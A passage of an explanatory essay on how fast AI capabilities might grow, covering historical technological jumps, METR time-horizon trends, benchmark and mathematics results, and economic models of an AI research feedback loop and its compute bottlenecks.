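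No one will run that experiment on monkeys, but researchers could try something similar with AI. They could take a series of increasingly capable models, let groups of each model leave notes for their successors, and reward the groups for what they achieve over many generations. If the benefit of the notes appeared suddenly at some level of ability, that would strengthen the hominid argument. For now the argument rests on one species, and Christiano's reply gives reason to doubt that this species is a good guide to anything people improve on purpose.

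### Jumps in earlier technologies

The history of technology has many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group greatly expanded by 2020, looked for advances that suddenly put a measure years ahead of its trend. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, some of which they rewarded with bounties. They then picked measures for which they could find historical data, and decided whether each trend was linear, exponential or made up of several distinct periods.

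They measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress, so the jump is worth 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

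They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. There were 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large, but most occurred in trends so short or patchy that a departure from the trend wasn't surprising. Only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 affected 12 trends and came from the ten events below.

| Year | Advance | Change in the record |
|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure went from 13 to 62.5 metres |
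| 1858 | The *Great Eastern* steamship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| 1858 and 1866 | First two transatlantic telegraph cables | A short message took hours, then minutes, rather than over a week |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Highest shot went from about 1 mile to 25 miles |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | About four times as fast as the best liner |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span nearly doubled |
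| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight went from about 2 times that of TNT to about 4,500 times |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Moscow to New York went from about 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest working temperature went from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero |

Several of these advances were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit targets much smaller than a city, and its barrel needed frequent replacement. The first Atlantic cable was very slow and failed after about a month. Grace (2020) estimates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would have delivered any message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

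Jumps were concentrated in measures of this sort. The 16 trends for a single product feature, such as the height of a building, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none. This fits the earlier argument that competition smooths progress in what buyers care about, but three trends are few, and value is hard enough to measure that AI Impacts could have missed some jumps.

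Nuclear weapons were both a jump and very important. Earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, so AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress. Grace lists several possible contributing factors. Physicists had recently discovered a new source of energy, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth trying to build one on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a critical mass, so a much smaller bomb of the same design wouldn't have worked. An AI breakthrough would look most like this if someone found a new principle late and a rich organisation immediately put vast resources into it, which is close to what Byrnes expects.

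The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed that the record-holding liner reached six years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes took another sixteen years to gain the range of roughly 1,600 miles they needed, and they got much faster during that time. The Atlantic speed record therefore rose by all those years of progress at once. Anyone tracking both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. AI systems could likewise be very fast at a job years before they are reliable enough to do it alone.

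The jumps often coincided with a sharp change in the rate of progress. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If this pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if the jump itself had little effect.

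### What the base rate can show

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it examined. The researchers describe this as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump, because they deliberately looked for technologies that might have. Their results also depend on judgments about the earlier trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had followed a hyperbola, a curve that heads towards infinity at a fixed date. The Royal Navy's largest ships fit the hyperbola better.

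Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read about each one, and judged whether progress had been abrupt. He thought progress had jumped in 19, might have in 13 and probably hadn't in 18. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. But his method introduces a different bias, since he relied on quick personal judgments and suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

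Both studies imply a chance of about 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade, that a given trend will have a large, robust jump. That is low enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts such a jump in a particular measure at a particular time, such as when AI reaches human level.

It is much weaker evidence that nothing important will jump. A commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, whether in reasoning, writing code or something else. If there were 50 such abilities, each with an independent 1% chance of jumping in a decade, the chance of at least one jump would be about 40%. Real abilities are related, so the true figure would be lower, but one trend's base rate still doesn't measure the chance that at least one of them will jump.

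Another commenter doubted that continuity matters much if only specialists can see it. Europeans improved their ships over centuries, but the Aztecs met the results all at once. A government that pays no attention to AI could be caught off guard in the same way, even if AI improves smoothly. Sempere replied that he had counted radar as a jump despite its many intermediate versions, partly because it arrived fast enough to change the war for German submarines.

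Ngo suggested that AI may be better compared with a narrower group of technologies, those in fields where an essential resource was getting exponentially cheaper, as happened in work that relies on DNA sequencing. If a new idea is more valuable when more computing is available, then an idea discovered later, when computing is cheaper, causes a more abrupt jump. Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump in AI to about 30%, though he admitted this wasn't a principled calculation. He also noted that historical rates might apply only while humans do the research.

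Measuring jumps in years of ordinary progress is also a problem for AI, because AI progresses so much in a year. If an ability doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. To reach AI Impacts' smallest category of jump, which is ten years of progress, a model that could do five-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that could do tasks taking a person about 360 years of full-time work. AI could therefore transform the world in two years without producing the kind of jump that the historical studies counted.

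### Longer tasks

The seven-month figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives models self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on many of the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take two hours for skilled people with little prior knowledge of the project. The model may finish them much faster, and it may be far better or worse at other kinds of work.

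The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Progress has since sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the recent doubling time at three to four months. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed, and predicts a slowdown once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

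The horizon trend appears to have sped up, not jumped. The largest recent step was between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. On the old seven-month trend, that increase would have taken almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 was roughly six months early. In January, Cotra had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but she soon thought that forecast was too conservative.

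However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean it had barely improved on its predecessor, while the high end would put it about two years ahead of the old trend, still far short of ten years. The interval is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks, so few were hard enough to help locate its limit. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks, so a real jump beyond that point would have been hard to recognise.

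Part of the trend could also come from the way METR converts human time into difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This could make progress look too fast while the best models were passing through that range. But it can't explain the speed-up since GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, which already had a horizon of over two hours.

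The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. METR may have hired better people for the harder tasks, which could affect the slope, but this possibility is untested.

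The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steep trend therefore describes tasks whose answers a computer can check, and nobody yet has a comparable trend for judgment.

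METR's original paper found that an exponential curve fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which is roughly what a strong feedback loop might produce. The later speed-up weakens that finding, but a single change of pace does not establish hyperbolic growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes that possibility seriously, but still describes the past few years as "rapid but largely steady progress".

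### Puzzle scores

The scores on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, look much more like a jump. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule and must apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%. Mowshowitz quotes this result from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

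A percentage score can make steady improvement look sudden. At 3%, a model gets one question right for every 32 it gets wrong. Suppose this ratio improves ninefold every six months. The score goes from 3% to 22%, then to 72%, then to 96%. It rises 50 points in the middle six months, even though the ratio improves at the same rate throughout. The first and last scores would fit either this path or a real jump, so anyone claiming a jump would need to show that a particular model broke the trend in between.

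Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, so almost 30 points came from the software around the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so most of the rise doesn't depend on special software.

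Scores start low partly because benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, since a test that models can already pass isn't worth releasing. Scores on each new test therefore begin near zero even if AI has been improving steadily for years. Still, abilities that models clearly lacked in March 2026 were common to at least two companies' models by November, which is good evidence that progress was fast but only weak evidence that it came in one step.

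### Solved problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody designed them to be hard for AI and mathematicians had been trying to solve them for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

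By AI Impacts' method, this gain of 32 problems is a jump of more than thirty years if the earlier trend is the average since 1992. If the trend is instead the rate in the best previous year, the gain is eight years' worth of progress, just below the ten-year threshold. Many separate results produced the gain over several months, so it could equally be the start of a much faster trend. In Grace's cases, jumps and faster trends usually occurred together.

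Some of the suddenness comes from counting only solved problems, because a model that can do most of a proof adds nothing to the total. Famous open problems are also ones that people have tried and failed to solve, so many of them are somewhat beyond the best human work. A model that improves steadily may solve almost none of them for years and then become able to solve many at around the same time.

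The ease of copying a model also multiplies the effect. In October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems in a single day. It had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and each published result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). A company with a slightly better model can try thousands of problems at once and announce the successes together, while a mathematician who becomes slightly better than everyone else can still work on only a few a year.

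Lists of solved problems can also grow when someone records an old solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the status of 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list. Late updates are unlikely to explain much of djbinder's count, because mathematicians keep track of their most famous problems. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, made up only about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure, 21%, for OpenAI's October papers.

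The count is therefore probably a recent jump of the kind AI Impacts described when discussing AlphaZero. AI Impacts said such jumps would make it expect more of them near human-level AI.

But worse versions did come first, as Christiano would have predicted. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold medals at a competition for high-school students. In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, ruling out exceptions in the outer quarter of the region where they were still possible. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the full hypothesis. The weaker result was a major advance and came from a rival company, but it had been public for only about six weeks when the full hypothesis was proved.

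## The feedback loop in which AI improves AI: the basic model

In AI Impacts' version of Good's argument, people use their intelligence to improve almost everything except the human brain, the main source of that intelligence. But AI could work on its own successors, and if each improvement makes the next one easier, progress should speed up. The loop could start once AI is good enough at AI development, perhaps well before it reaches human level in general.

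AI Impacts wasn't persuaded by the feedback-loop argument in 2018, because positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. For example, faster chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers design faster chips, yet decades of this have produced no explosion. AI Impacts listed two things that could make the argument strong: a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, and quantitative models that suggest very fast growth.

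Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected extremely rapid technological growth once machines could do research. In his toy model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this model omits the growing number of researchers that has been needed to keep chips improving at the same pace.

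Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the technical report that opens with Good's passage, framed the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking power an AI gains when it uses its thinking power to improve itself. Yudkowsky discussed many historical cases but left a formal model as the next step.

### From researchers to growth rates

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. Applied to AI software, it is

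dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so if this year's methods need a third as much computing as last year's for the same performance, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is the amount of research labour, counted in researchers of some fixed standard.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

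The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. If β is 0, earlier progress doesn't make later progress harder.

With human researchers, E depends on how many people a company hires. Full automation ties it to A instead. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, all running AI researchers. If better software lets each chip run twice as many of them, the company has twice as much research labour. So E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on how many chips there are. Substituting kA for E gives

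growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the software improves at a constant percentage rate. The condition for acceleration is usually written r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Solomonoff's toy model follows the same equation with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0, so it has no diminishing returns.

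The value of r also determines how much extra labour it takes to keep software improving at a steady rate. Each time A doubles, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 1.4 if r is 2 and 4 if r is 0.5. Under full automation, E doubles each time A doubles. That is more than enough labour if r is 2, but only half of what is needed if r is 0.5.

The same reasoning explains why most feedback loops don't explode. If chips that are twice as fast make chip designers only 10% more productive, E is proportional to about A^0.14 instead of A, and r would have to be above 7 for progress to accelerate. AI research is unusual because, after full automation, the product does all the research. AI Impacts asked for a reason to expect an exceptional loop, and this is a fairly good one, but it depends on AI being able to do all the work.

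Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1+λ−β. Like the ratio λ/β, this exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is above β. The two are also nearly equal when β is close to 1, which makes them easy to confuse. But if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3. Below, r always means the ratio.

### Estimates of r

The best-known attempt to measure r for modern AI is by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by counting papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. For language models, they counted papers tagged with both natural language processing and deep learning. To measure output, they had only an average rate of improvement in software efficiency for each field, so they assumed that progress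 had been steady.

Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean progress accelerates after full automation. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill also used a different measure of input, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and staff a weight of one third, so research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, which makes r roughly 0.96, just below the threshold.

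The method for the paper counts comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who applied it to several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. They had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program: 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and a daily count of its developers' tests. They converted gains in strength into equivalent savings in computing and fitted the equation to the whole series.

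| Area | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
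| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |

The chess result is a reason for caution about the others. A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. For Stockfish, that gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, while the full series gives 0.83. Division works when input and output have both grown steadily for a long time, but it can be far off otherwise. For example, if the same ten people keep improving a program for years, input growth is zero and division gives an infinite r, however quickly they are running out of ideas.

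Nobody had a full data series for the AI fields, only a single average growth rate for each. Erdil and colleagues' more careful method therefore gave almost the same result for computer vision as simple division did (1.44 and 1.45). With so little data, the true values could be well below the central estimates, as they were for chess. They could also be higher, since a chess program is a narrow product with one obvious goal and may run out of easy improvements sooner than the AI fields do.

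Economists' estimates imply an r of about 0.3 for the US economy, so AI software looks unusual even on the less favourable figures. This partly meets AI Impacts' request for quantitative models. The central estimates suggest very fast growth, but someone who expects the loop to fade could accept nearly all of the data.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Their averages over the three fields were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so λ−β is 0.39. Every doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

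The calculation starts from an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, which means the computing needed to train an AI to a given level halves in that time. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and so on. After about eight and a half doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate is ten times higher. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

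If λ−β is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. If λ were 0.71 and β were still 1.01, the difference would be −0.3 and each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before. Nine doublings would take almost nine years.

| Doublings | Software quality | Months if λ−β = 0.39 | Months if λ−β = 0 | Months if λ−β = −0.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 11 | 14 | 17 |
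| 6 | 64 times | 15 | 27 | 48 |
| 9 | 512 times | 17 | 41 | 107 |

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. After three doublings, the accelerating path is only about three months ahead of steady progress and six months ahead of the fading path. An outside observer with noisy measurements of software quality might not know which path progress was following for most of a year.

The tenfold speedup gains the company only about two extra years of progress in the first 17 months, because the nine doublings completed in that time would have taken 41 months at the old pace. Most of the effect comes afterwards. If the equation held indefinitely, the doublings would keep getting shorter, and software quality would become infinite after 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling.

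Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth, and says people who use these models expect them to stop matching reality before then. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1, because physical and computational limits cap how good software can get. The example therefore depends on r staying near its current estimate through at least a 370-fold improvement, and no one knows whether those limits allow that much.

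### What software quality should measure

The step from A to E assumes that doubling A doubles research labour. This is true by definition if A measures how efficiently a trained AI runs, since the same chips can run twice as many copies. But existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency. More efficient training gives a company a smarter AI, and it isn't clear how many extra researchers that is equivalent to.

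The answer could change the result. Chan and colleagues' averages give an r of 1.39. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth only 1.5 times as much research labour, the effective value falls to 0.81 and progress fades. If it is worth three times as much, the effective value rises to 2.2. Two METR researchers and seven other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). In a note on the paper, METR calls the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

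Smarter AI may be worth more than the equation allows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research depends only on the total quantity of labour, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Radford. That seems unlikely, and a million copies of a weak AI may likewise be a poor substitute for one strong AI. Ord says that a model in which A measures efficiency describes only a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also choose to make its successors smarter.

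Tadepalli's own estimate of r relies mainly on how much computing an AI needs to run. The amount needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, not counting hardware improvements. That figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, so he combined it with three estimates based on training and got a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

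This uses the right kind of efficiency, but it relies on the simple method that failed for chess. In Tadepalli's simulations, r is above 1 in 56% of cases, which leaves it very uncertain whether r exceeds 1. He found that the rate of efficiency progress was by far the biggest source of uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion would occur, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could presumably measure the rate much better than outsiders can.

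### Other causes of past progress

The estimates also come from years when AI companies were buying chips as fast as they could, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to work with a roughly fixed stock. Some new methods, such as the transformer, help mainly in large training runs, so growth in computing may have produced part of the apparent return to research labour. If it did, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill's rough adjustment for the chips that experiments need would cut all their estimates to a third of their value, which puts them below 1. However, Whitfill and Wu got conflicting results from two ways of modelling this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

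Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates of software progress count only improvements in a model's initial training, although later training and the tools around the model have improved a lot. If output grew faster than the estimates assume, r is higher. Measures of input based on a few companies also miss researchers elsewhere. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting it would lower the growth rate of input and raise r.

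Paper counts can understate or overstate the research that contributed to language models. These models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers, and that idea owes much to computer vision. A count of language papers would miss the vision research behind it, but including all of computer vision would add many papers that had nothing to do with language models.

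These problems point in different directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. The adjustment for chips could be the largest, and it applies specifically to the situation the model is meant to describe. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are therefore a weaker reason to expect acceleration than they look, though the errors are too uncertain to show that r is below 1.

### Why λ cannot be capped by itself

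In Chan and colleagues' example, λ is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1, because extra people working at the same time usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a value above 1 unrealistic.

The estimate of β depends on the estimate of λ, so it would be wrong to correct this by lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01. That calculation would make the difference −0.01, and the acceleration would disappear.

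The data show roughly how fast research input and software quality grew. If both grew steadily, the equation requires λ times the growth rate of input to equal β times the growth rate of quality. That fixes the ratio of λ to β, but not the value of either. With a ratio of 1.39, a λ of 1.40 goes with a β of 1.01, and a λ of 1 goes with a β of 0.72. If extra researchers were less useful than the estimate assumed, the progress they made must have been easier than it assumed.

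Estimates of β for the whole economy also depend on the value assumed for λ. Forethought reports that a well-known estimate of β falls from 3.1 to 2.4 if λ is 0.75 instead of 1. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much in estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues examined 67 years of US figures in which research input and productivity rose almost in step, and calculated that the figures were worth only about three independent data points for this purpose.

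For AI fields, the separate estimates are even less precise. In the same study, the 90% interval for λ in computer vision ran from 0.29 to 6.02. That range is too wide for the central estimate of 1.40 to show that researchers working in parallel make each other more productive.

Correcting λ properly leaves r unchanged, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. The table keeps the ratio at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

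| λ | β | Months until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 | About 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 | About 4,000-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 | About 15 million-fold |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Two people could agree that r is 1.39 and still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast. The software improvement in the last column matters at least as much as the number of months. A 370-fold improvement seems plausible, given how much efficiency has already improved, but a 15-million-fold improvement might exceed what is physically possible. If λ is low, software could reach its physical limits before progress became ten times faster.

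### A fast burst with r below 1

Ho and Whitfill note that r mainly determines what happens in the long run. The worked example also starts from today's pace, which assumes that progress doesn't speed up as soon as automation is complete. In practice, a company might suddenly have far more research labour.

Chan and colleagues estimate how much research work AI could do with OpenAI's computing, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model produces). In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands of human ones. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that an AI as good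 as an expert would need no more computing to run than today's models, but the first one might need more.

Even a tiny fraction of that increase would matter. If full automation multiplies research labour by 26 in the fading case, where λ is 0.71 and β is 1.01, progress immediately becomes ten times faster and the first doubling takes about two weeks. Each later doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. After about 17 months, progress has slowed to its pace before automation, but the software has doubled eleven times and is about 2,000 times better. In the accelerating example, which had no initial boost, it was about 500 times better after the same period.

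An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a fast takeoff measured in months. The burst would be smaller if experiments had to wait for chips. It would also be less sudden if AI took over research gradually, because the extra labour would then arrive over several years and some of it would already be contributing to today's pace of progress.

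## What could slow the feedback loop

In the basic model, the only thing that slows the loop is that ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues list several other possible limits. AI researchers could run short of computing power for experiments or of data to train on. People might still have to do some tasks, and training runs take time no matter how many researchers there are. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the effect of any shortage depends on whether a company can make up for it with more of something else. They also note that the loop could accelerate for a while, then stop accelerating once a shortage begins to limit it.

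### Computing power for experiments

Suppose an AI company has 100 times as many researchers but the same chips. If every idea needs a large test run, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips, and research will hardly speed up. It could speed up a great deal if they can design better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input replaces another. If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. A standard formula for combining the two inputs is

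research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ−1)/σ

K is computing power, L is research labour, and the halves give them equal weight. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^½ × L^½. In the table, computing power stays at 1 and only labour increases.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
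| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can only double the research effort. If σ is 2, extra researchers keep helping.

Whitfill and Wu worked out how the feedback loop depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the basic condition still holds, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula, which is 3 if the weight is one third. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if earlier discoveries make later ones easier to find (β below 0). But then a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

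They tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 firm-years in total. For each firm-year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the chip rental price and the computing power used for research. They then looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips got cheaper relative to wages. It rose enough to give an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes.

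Then they changed the input from raw computing power to the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is below the theoretical minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because computing got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves but the largest training run needs ten times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies shifted their spending from staff towards computing. If the relevant input is raw computing, they bought more of it as its price fell, as firms do when one input can replace another. But if the relevant input is full-size experiments, companies spent more on them even as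 they became more expensive, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant throughout the data. The −0.10 is meant to measure how companies responded to changes in that number, but the assumption rules out any changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. As for the 2.58, if raw computing were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Ten years of hiring by four companies also can't show what would happen if research labour grew 10,000-fold on the same chips.

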